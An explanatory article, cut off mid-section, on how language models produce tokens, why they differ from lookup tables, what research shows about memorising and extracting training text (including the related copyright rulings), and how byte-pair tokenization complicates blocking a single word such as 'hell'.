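# Why a Language Model Is Not a Lookup Table, and What It Takes to Stop It Saying a Particular Word

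## How a language model produces a word

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far. A simple procedure then picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The program has no list of sentences to use and no setting that turns each word on or off.

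Suppose a company runs a homework helper for children and does not want it to write "hell". If the helper worked from stock replies, an employee could search them for the word and delete it. A language model has no such entry to delete. "Hell" is also an awkward target because it is mild, has innocent uses, such as in a lesson on Dante, and forms the first four letters of "hello". The company's other options depend on how the model produces the word.

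### Tokens

The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a byte (the unit in which computers store text). Each model has a vocabulary, a fixed list of all the tokens it can read and write, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits incoming text into tokens from that list. Each token has a number, which only gives its place in the list. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), one token in a short question about *The Origin of Species* has the number 104,807, so the vocabulary used there must have more than 100,000 entries.

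In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached. A capital letter can make a different token, so " hell", with its leading space, is typically one token and "Hell" another. A model can also spell the same word with several shorter tokens. Other languages use more tokens per word. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

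### One step of generation

The tokenizer splits the text "What the" into two tokens, "What" and " the", each with its own number. The model replaces each number with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers learned in training. These vectors don't indicate the order of the tokens, so the simplest design adds a second vector to each one to represent the token's position.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The standard design is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a set of running totals, one per token position. Each component computes something from the current total and adds the result back to it. Two kinds of component do most of the computation.

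An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a relevance score for the current position and every position before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j up to and including i

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from position j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position j receives. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for this with two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road because it was "too tired" in one and "too wide" in the other. The vector for "it" has to draw on "chicken" in the first sentence and on "road" in the second. In "What the", attention makes the vector at " the" depend on "What". Without that dependence, almost any English noun would be a reasonable continuation.

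A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Its units, called neurons, each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. In the classic version, a neuron is inactive if its sum is negative. If the sum is positive, the neuron adds its own vector, scaled by the sum, to the running total, making certain tokens more or less likely. The original transformer of 2017 had vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Models now stack dozens of layers, and the running total shifts from mostly representing the current token in the early layers to mostly representing the next token in the late ones.

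At the end, the model compares the final vector at the last position, h, with one output vector for each entry in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. This yields one raw score per token, its logit:

zᵢ = h · uᵢ

where uᵢ is the output vector of token i. (Many models use the same vectors here as at the input.) The output vector for " hell" is the same in every sentence. Whether it scores high depends on h, and h depends on the whole context, meaning all the tokens before the one the model is about to write.

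Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where n is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that a token's probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens as well as its own. It also follows that softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, however unsuitable the token is.

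### Choosing the token

This example uses an imaginary vocabulary with only five entries. The table gives each entry's invented logit after "What the" and its probability at three settings of a number called the temperature.

| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hell" | 5.00 | 0.950 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| " heck" | 3.24 | 0.028 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| " doctor" | 2.83 | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
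| " data" | 2.54 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| " sign" | 2.14 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The middle column is plain softmax. For " hell", exp(5.00) is about 148.4, the five exponentials add up to about 212.1, and 148.4 divided by 212.1 is 0.70.

The network outputs only these probabilities, so a separate step has to pick a token. Greedy choice takes the most probable one, so it writes " hell" every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes " hell" if the number is below 0.70, " heck" if it is between 0.70 and 0.82, and so on down the list. Neither method works well in its pure form. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, greedy text is generic and often repetitive. Pure sampling produces strange sentences because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unsuitable tokens, which are each very improbable but together come up often enough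 to cause trouble.

The usual compromise is to divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most probable token. Near zero, the result is the same as always choosing that token (greedy choice). A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Some systems also discard the least probable tokens, for instance by keeping only the 50 most probable (top-k sampling) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some threshold (top-p sampling).

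None of this helps much in getting rid of a word. In the example, a lower and supposedly safer temperature makes " hell" more likely, and a higher one makes it less likely only by making the other tokens more likely, sensible or not. *Exercise*, a University of Southern California worksheet built around a small model called TinyLlama, lets students change the temperature and watch the probabilities shift while the model's raw scores stay the same.

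Small probabilities also accumulate over many tokens. If " hell" had a probability of one in ten thousand at every step (an invented figure), the chance of it appearing at least once in a thousand tokens would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10 per cent.

### The loop, and the probability of a whole text

Once the procedure has chosen " hell", that token joins the context, which now reads "What the hell", and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next token. This continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. (Real systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating arithmetic, which does not change the outcome.)

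Since each step gives a probability for one token given everything before it, multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". *Transformers (Part 2), Pretraining* (He, 2026) applies the rule to "a turtle swims in the ocean" by multiplying the probability of "a" by that of "turtle" given "a", then by that of "swims" given "a turtle", and so on to the end. A language model can therefore also be described as a way to score texts, and Heintz (2026) treats the two descriptions as equivalent. Heintz gives an example from speech recognition, where a model should score "I saw a van" above the similar-sounding "eyes awe of an".

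To continue the invented example, suppose that " is" has probability 0.45 after "What the hell", " going" then has 0.30, and " on" then has 0.97. The probability that "What the" continues as "hell is going on" is 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.97, or about 0.09. That number is the product of four separate computations and isn't stored in the model. A different token at any step would have changed what came next. Students using the USC worksheet can see this by clicking on a word early in a generated sentence and swapping in one of the alternatives. The model then writes a new ending from that point.

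The same word can therefore be nearly certain in one place and nearly impossible in another. To use invented figures, a model might give " hell" a probability of 0.95 after "It will be a cold day in", and one in a hundred million after "Grease the tin and preheat the". Only the context differs between the two cases. The parameters, which are the numbers set by training, are the same, and so is the output vector for " hell". So it makes little sense to ask how likely a model is to write "hell" without specifying the context. A chatbot's context includes more than the user sees, because the company running it normally puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the conversation.

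### Training on the next token

Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. Engineers then run an enormous quantity of text through the model. At each position the model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows in the text. The measure of error, or loss, is

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

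If the text reads "What the hell" and the model assigned " hell" a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36 (using natural logarithms). If the text reads "What the heck", the loss is 2.12, because the model assigned " heck" a probability of only 0.12. The training program averages the loss over many positions, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the average, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction.

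Suppose the text did read "What the heck". It follows from calculus that training pushes the logit of the correct token, " heck", up with a strength of 1 minus its probability, here 0.88. It pushes the logit of every other token down with a strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.70 for " hell" and only 0.04 for " sign". Training on a sentence containing "heck" therefore also makes "hell" slightly less likely in that context, even though "hell" doesn't appear in the sentence.

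But the logits are results of the whole computation, not parameters, so the training program has to change the parameters that produced them, which are in the output vectors, the neurons, the attention heads in every layer, and the input vectors. Jurafsky and Martin write, "Training adjusts all the weights of the network" ("weight" is another name for a parameter). A single example changes most of them by a tiny amount and some not at all. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

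Nearly all of those parameters are shared across words. The neurons and attention heads that help produce " hell" after "What the" also help produce "What the doctor ordered" and unrelated text such as cake recipes. The way a finished model uses "hell" is the sum of tiny adjustments from a huge number of training passages, most of which don't contain the word.

### From base model to chatbot

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity, which could plausibly come next on a page of such requests.

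Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to example instructions and responses, but counts only the tokens of the response. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and training makes the better one more probable and the worse one less so. Jurafsky and Martin note that this feedback "also tells the language model what not to say". The last stage rewards correct answers to problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

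Training by reward works differently from the next-token loss, and Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, take the procedure apart. The model writes several complete replies to a prompt. A scoring function gives each reply a single number. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. There is no correct next token anywhere in this procedure; the score belongs to the reply as a whole, although what changes is still the probability of each token. The usual objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

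average of [reward / c − KL(new model ‖ starting model)]

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce text that receives reward but is no longer fluent.

Training can only score replies that the model writes, so the starting probabilities matter a great deal. Clay and colleagues tried to teach several small models to recite a film quotation about a box of chocolates, rewarding only the complete line. One model produced the line 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Another never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, and still never did afterwards. A third started at about 0.5 per cent and ended at 10 per cent with the all-or-nothing reward, but near 50 per cent when near misses earned partial credit.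 These are toy tasks, but they let the researchers measure the starting probability exactly, which is hard with more realistic ones.

Reward training may also change less than its results suggest. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reward training on reasoning tasks. The researchers gave both versions the same text and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position. More than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no difference under one training method, and more than 98 per cent under a more conservative one. The improvement came from the few positions that changed. Swapping a small share of the new model's token choices into the old model's output restored the gains, and the reverse swap removed them. At the changed positions, training had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already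 candidates. These results concern reasoning, and rewards for politeness may not produce the same pattern.

### Is it prediction?

People often call language models "next-token predictors", and some conclude that the models are "just" guessing. People disagree about whether the name is fair, partly because it mixes a question about how the models work with one about what they can do.

The name describes the mechanics fairly well. Pretraining scores the model on predicting the next token, and a finished chatbot still produces one set of next-token probabilities at a time. Jurafsky and Martin describe answering a question and following an instruction as "all just predicting tokens". The Qwen team's figures support this view, at least for reasoning, because at most positions the reward-trained model's probabilities are close to those of the model it started from.

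During pretraining there is a real next token to predict, and a probability of 0.70 for " hell" after "What the" is an estimate of how often human writers continue that way. When a chatbot answers a question, there is no existing text for its answer to match. Its probabilities describe what it tends to write, which after reward training reflects what scored well as well as what people write. If a company has penalised swearing, its chatbot might give " hell" a probability of one in a million after the same words. That would be far too low as an estimate of how often people write " hell" there, but it would correctly describe how often the chatbot does.

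The name has also misled people about how the model arrives at its probabilities. The USC worksheet calls the coherence of generated text "an effect of chaining, not evidence of a plan". Fluent text alone does not prove planning, but chaining does not rule it out, since the computation behind a single token can be as elaborate as the network allows. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing rhymed verse had internal activity representing the coming rhyme well before the end of the line, and when they altered that activity, the model wrote something different.

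In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander objects more broadly that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses levels of description. He argues that an AI is a next-token predictor at the same level at which a human is a predictor of the next piece of sense data, and that the two descriptions are poor at the same levels. The comparison with brains is contestable, but he does not need it for his narrower point that knowing what task shaped a system tells you rather little about what goes on inside it.

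For the company with the homework helper, "prediction" adequately describes the model's output but is misleading about how the model produces it. The probability of " hell" also depends on the instructions in the context and on every round of training since the first, while "prediction" suggests that the word is likely only where people usually write it.

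## What a model stores and what it computes

In the early 2010s, the IBM team that ran Watson had much the same problem as the company with the homework helper. Watson was the computer that beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To help it with informal English, the team gave it the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions written by the public. Watson could not tell polite words from rude ones, and in a test it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’*, reports that the 35-person team then removed the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory and built a filter to stop it swearing.

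The team could delete the Urban Dictionary because Watson kept its sources as documents. To answer a question, Watson searched them for passages that might hold the answer, drew candidate answers from those passages and scored the candidates. After the deletion, no search could return a passage from the Urban Dictionary, and every other document was unchanged. Deletion was less suitable for the unwanted output that came from Wikipedia, because the team presumably wanted to keep that source, but a filter could catch that output.

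Many chatbots now search the web or a company's files while they answer, and an employee can delete one of those files much as IBM did. The language model that reads the files and writes the answer doesn't contain a collection of files like this.

### Lookup tables and n-gram models

A lookup table is a finite list of pairs, each with a unique key and a value. To use it, a program finds the key that exactly matches the input and returns its value. If no key matches, there is no value to return. Because each value is stored in its own pair, deleting a pair changes the result only for that key.

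The nearest thing to this in language modelling is the n-gram model, a standard method before neural networks replaced it. It looks only at the previous n − 1 words and counts what followed them in some collection of text:

P(next word | previous words) = count(previous words, then next word) / count(previous words)

With n = 3, the model predicts each word from the previous two. The table shows invented counts for "what the", chosen to match the probabilities in the earlier five-token example.

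| Previous words | Next word | Count | Probability | Probability without the "hell" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what the | hell | 70 | 0.70 | none |
| what the | heck | 12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| what the | doctor | 8 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| what the | data | 6 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| what the | sign | 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Anyone can delete the first row. The total for "what the" then drops from 100 to 30, the other four words divide the probability in proportion to their counts, and the model never again writes "hell" after "what the". The word may still follow "go to", but a search of the next-word column finds every row that contains it. Deleting those rows doesn't affect "hello", which is a separate word with its own rows, but it does remove the rows from essays on Dante unless someone excludes them by hand.

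Most real n-gram models use smoothing, which takes a little probability from the words seen after a context and gives it to words never seen there. Smoothing would give "hell" a small probability again after the deletion, so the engineer would also have to remove the word from the model's word list, which is still easy.

### Counting the rows

Two words of context are too few to produce sensible paragraphs, but a lookup table with longer contexts needs far more rows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible contexts of ten tokens, and each needs its own row. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far too few to store them all. Its training text, about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, would fill fewer than one row in 10³⁶, even if every ten-token context in it were different.

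Most of those 10⁵⁰ contexts are gibberish, so the figure overstates the case. Suppose only 20 tokens are plausible at each step (an invented number). There are then about 10¹³ plausible ten-token contexts, and the training text could cover a fair share of them. But there are about 10²⁶ plausible contexts of twenty tokens, and about 10¹³⁰ of a hundred tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The argument still holds, but it needs contexts longer than ten tokens. A model gives reasonable probabilities after paragraphs that nobody has written before, which it cannot do by finding a matching row.

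One could object that every language model is, in a logical sense, equivalent to a lookup table. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and anyone with unlimited paper could write out every input with the model's output probabilities.

This is true of the model's outputs, but it doesn't explain how the model produces them. A printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator give the same answer for every product up to 1,000 times 1,000. Someone can erase 7 × 8 from the printed table without changing any other entry. The calculator doesn't store the products, so an engineer who wanted it to fail only on 7 × 8 would have to add a special rule. Even the imaginary table for a language model would not help much, because softmax never gives a token zero probability, so every row would contain a figure for " hell".

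### Neurons that add

The counting argument shows only that a model must do something other than look up whole contexts. Some of the best evidence of what it does comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't use a table with a row for each combination of month and interval. It also doesn't move six steps around a circle, although its internal vectors for the months lie roughly on one.

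They showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Activity from the August question made it complete an unrelated sum with 14 or, for unclear reasons, 114. Copying activity from month questions into sums gave the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time and never produced a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied activity produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so the error often came in converting the sum to a month.

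Much of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. They fall into groups, and each group tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neurons represent each remainder as an angle on a circle. For 18 + 4, a remainder of 2 on division by 20 leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 as possible sums below 100. A remainder of 22 on division by 50 leaves 22 and 72, so only 22 fits both. The small divisors help separate the right answer from nearby numbers, though they may look redundant. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons that track odd and even, some probability shifted from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

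Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the remaining neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. With one exception, the neurons the researchers picked out for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. Removing them to stop the model from computing what comes six months after August would also make it worse at sums and clock times.

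The study covers one model and one kind of problem, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February. That step may resemble a small lookup. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a less orderly calculation in a closely related model, Llama 3 8B. It attributes that model's sums to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to some simple pattern in the numbers. In both accounts, several neurons act together to produce the answer, and the same neurons help with other sums.

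### Text that models can recite

Models also store text, sometimes a lot of it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that both sides in the copyright lawsuits over training data had described the models too simply. Authors have called language models giant copy machines, and AI companies have replied that the models contain only statistical correlations.

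They moved a window along each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and used the chain rule to compute the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because an exact match becomes less likely with every token. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.9 would get all 50 right only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

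By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The biggest exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the model, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter*, wrote a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. At almost every step, the right next token was by far the most probable.

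A model's size strongly affects how much text can be extracted from it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reported an extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* of 1.21 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 20.91 per cent for the largest (70 billion). Commercial chatbots can recite books too. In late summer 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 76.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguard (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 per cent or less.

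A model that continues a passage exactly may have stored it, or may have guessed a predictable ending. To separate the two, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared text from the training data with similar text that the model could not have seen. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. With ten-token continuations, it succeeded on 7.54 per cent of the passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, calibrated on articles written after its training ended, was 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

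To measure how much of a whole book a model had memorised, Cooper and colleagues paired the book with a later one by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. They removed quotations from older works from the later book, then found its most probable 50-token passage. Any passage in the earlier book with a higher probability than that one counted as memorised. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

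The probability thresholds were extremely low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, a probability of 10⁻²¹ averages about 0.38 per token, which is high for predicting a novelist's exact words but far too low for reciting a passage. At a thousand attempts a second, a model would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of producing a passage with that probability. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word.

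The model holds more than two-thirds of the novel by one reasonable standard and about an eighth by another. A lookup table could not produce that gap, because a row is either in the table or not. Training on the novel raised the probability of its sentences, greatly for some passages and slightly for others.

A looser standard can also inflate the figures. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises claims of near-total memorisation that rest on a measure called book memorization coverage. In the experiments behind those claims, researchers gave the model a summary of the passage to be written, ran the prompt 100 times, and counted each word that fell in any matching stretch. The result partly measures how well the model works from a summary.

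### How much fits in a parameter

A different line of research asks how much a model could store in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memory. They measured it in bits:

memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − L

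N is the number of sequences, S is the length of each, V is the size of the vocabulary, and L is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model, which equals −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the data. With sequences of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048, each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

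The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the method used to measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2, from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 from random data in a different set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small add-on modules instead of whole models and found a lower bound of 2.0 for those added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. These estimates are within a factor of five of one another, which is close enough for a rough calculation.

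Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits. Real text is more predictable than a random choice of tokens, and the 3.6 figure comes from far smaller models, but neither correction comes close to closing a gap of several thousand times, so the model cannot be storing its training text.

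A model can keep some of its training text because its capacity doesn't have to be spread evenly across all of it. At the same rate, a 70-billion-parameter model has room for about 31 gigabytes. Ordinary compression reduces a short novel to a few hundred kilobytes, so *Harry Potter* fits easily. Researchers only partly understand why a model keeps that book and not *Killer Instinct*, but an obvious possible reason is the number of copies and quotations on the web.

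When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. When given more text than they could hold, the models memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation the researchers mention is that a full model has to share information between passages to save space. If so, this sharing helps the models generalise and also prevents anyone from removing a single passage cleanly.

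### Is the model a copy?

Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains the works it can reproduce. In 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German music collecting society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the text a model outputs and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. The ruling went to appeal. The same year, the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was an infringing copy of its photographs, holding that the model did not store them. Getty's challenge, which the law firm Pinsent Masons previewed in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, is due in the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

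The Munich court returned to the question in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the AI music company Suno, and ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which lose some detail but are still copies. The article notes that this directly contradicts the London ruling.

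The experiments suggest that neither court's answer can be right for every model and every work. A judge would have good reason to find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, but not a copy of *Killer Instinct*. The JPEG comparison is fair as far as recovery goes, since in both cases a program reconstructs something close to the original from numbers that don't resemble it.

The comparison with a JPEG doesn't hold for deletion. A JPEG holds one picture, whereas the numbers that encode *Harry Potter* in a model also encode everything else the model can do. Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that courts have ordered bootleg DVDs destroyed and could do the same to an infringing model. That would be a drastic remedy, because it would destroy the whole model to remove one book.

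### Completing a text after its removal

A language model can complete a passage word for word even if every exact copy of it was deleted from the training text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them.

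A much stricter filter then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The model could still complete about 1 per cent of them. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, illustrates the difference with a line from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The model still completed the line when only exact copies were removed, but not after the strict filter. It correctly continued the list "Part I, Part II, Part III" with "Part IV" in both cases.

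For each deleted passage they checked that the model could still produce, Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the training text that differed just enough to escape the exact filter. The passages that got past the strict filter were mostly simple patterns such as Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the particular list. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on another model and found that many of the texts it could complete were software licences and similar boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions.

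Conversely, a model can learn to reproduce a text it has never seen intact. The same team took a recent text that a model had not seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of it, for example by replacing about half of the tokens, chosen at random, with random ones. After a short round of further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word.

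Cooper and colleagues argue that results like these don't make recitation poor evidence of memorisation, since a model that has seen a near-copy of a text has, for practical purposes, seen the text. That seems right, and it makes deletion harder. When IBM removed the Urban Dictionary from Watson, Watson could no longer quote it. But removing a text from a language model's training data works only if the near-copies are removed too, and filtering out single words, such as "hell", raises other difficulties.

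### How far the claim holds

A language model contains some texts nearly in full, even though it does not work like a lookup table. These texts are not stored in any particular place, so the model has no part that belongs to one text alone and could be removed.

Every model does contain one real lookup table, which gives the input vector for each token number by exact match, and it has a matching set of output vectors. Some researchers also describe the feed-forward layers as key–value memories, although their keys match inputs by degree and many of them contribute to each token. If an engineer deleted the output vector for " hell", the model would never write that token again, but it could still write the word using other tokens.

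## Listing every way the word can be spelled in tokens

The model writes tokens, so engineers who want to stop the homework helper from writing "hell" need a list of every token and every sequence of tokens that spells the word. The company first has to decide what counts as the word.

### What counts as "hell"

Linguists have debated for decades what a word is without agreeing, according to *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024). Language-processing research usually treats a word as a run of characters between spaces or other separators. This rule makes "hell" and "hello" different words, as the company would want, but "hell-bent" is one word or two depending on whether a hyphen counts as a separator.

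The company could draw the line in several places:

| What the company might count | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string | hell | Anyone who leaves out the apostrophe in "he'll" writes "hell", and in German "hell" means "bright" |
| Other capitals and spacing | Hell, HELL, h e l l | Hell is also a village in Norway |
| Inflections and compounds | hells, hellish, hellhole | "Hellenic" and "hellebore" (a garden plant) start the same way but are unrelated |
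| Misspellings and abbreviations | h3ll, heeell, wth | People keep inventing new ones |
| Other languages | Hölle, enfer, infierno | None of these contains the English word |
| The meaning | "the place where sinners burn" | It has no fixed string |

Stronger words can have a long list of forms. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f*ck’* describes a study of 1.7 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking regions. The researchers found 597 forms of swear words, including spellings such as "4rseholes", and 201 were forms of a single word. They left out social media, where people probably spell more freely, so even the count of 201 may have missed some forms. The only religious swear word in their data was "damn", which implies that they did not count "hell" as a swear word.

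A list of strings also can't distinguish different uses of a word. "Go to hell" is an insult, "Hell is other people" is a line from Sartre that a pupil may need for an essay, and Hell is a village in Norway. The tokenizer splits text based only on its characters, so " hell" is the same token in an insult as in an essay on Dante.

Suppose the company starts by counting only the four letters standing alone as a word, in lower case, with an initial capital, or in all capitals. Even this narrow definition covers a surprising number of token sequences because of how tokenizers get their vocabularies.

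### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress files. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma and Claude 2 among the models that use it.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, summarise the procedure. A program splits a large collection of text into bytes (an unaccented English letter is one byte), which form the initial vocabulary. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, joins them into a new token, and adds it to the vocabulary. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

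Take an invented collection of 25 words: " the" nine times, " hell" six times, " hello" five times, " help" three times and " shell" twice. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "h" + "e" | 25 | "he" |
| 2 | "he" + "l" | 16 | "hel" |
| 3 | " " + "hel" | 14 | " hel" |
| 4 | " hel" + "l" | 11 | " hell" |

To cut up a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. After these four merges, " hell" is one token, " hello" is " hell" plus "o", and " help" is " hel" plus "p". At the start of a text, with no space in front, "hell" becomes "hel" plus "l", because the last two merges need the space. " HELL" stays as five separate characters, because the collection contained no capitals.

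A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of merges, enough for several forms of any common word. Each form gets its own entry only if it was frequent enough in the text used to build the tokenizer, so a common profanity has several entries. A rare one, or a spelling like "4rseholes", usually has none and is split into pieces that also appear in harmless words. Engineers fix the vocabulary before training the model, and as *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out, the model cannot revise it.

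The tokenizer always applies its merges in the same order, so it splits a given text into the same sequence of tokens every time. This standard tokenization, which researchers call canonical, isn't always the one a person would guess. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary. The engineers therefore have to run the tokenizer on every form of "hell" to find out which tokens it uses.

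### A published list of swear-word tokens

Researchers who study unwanted output sometimes have to compile such a list themselves. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how often DistilGPT2, a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, would swear after the words "This man is a". They picked by hand the tokens that would count as bad output and listed them in an appendix.

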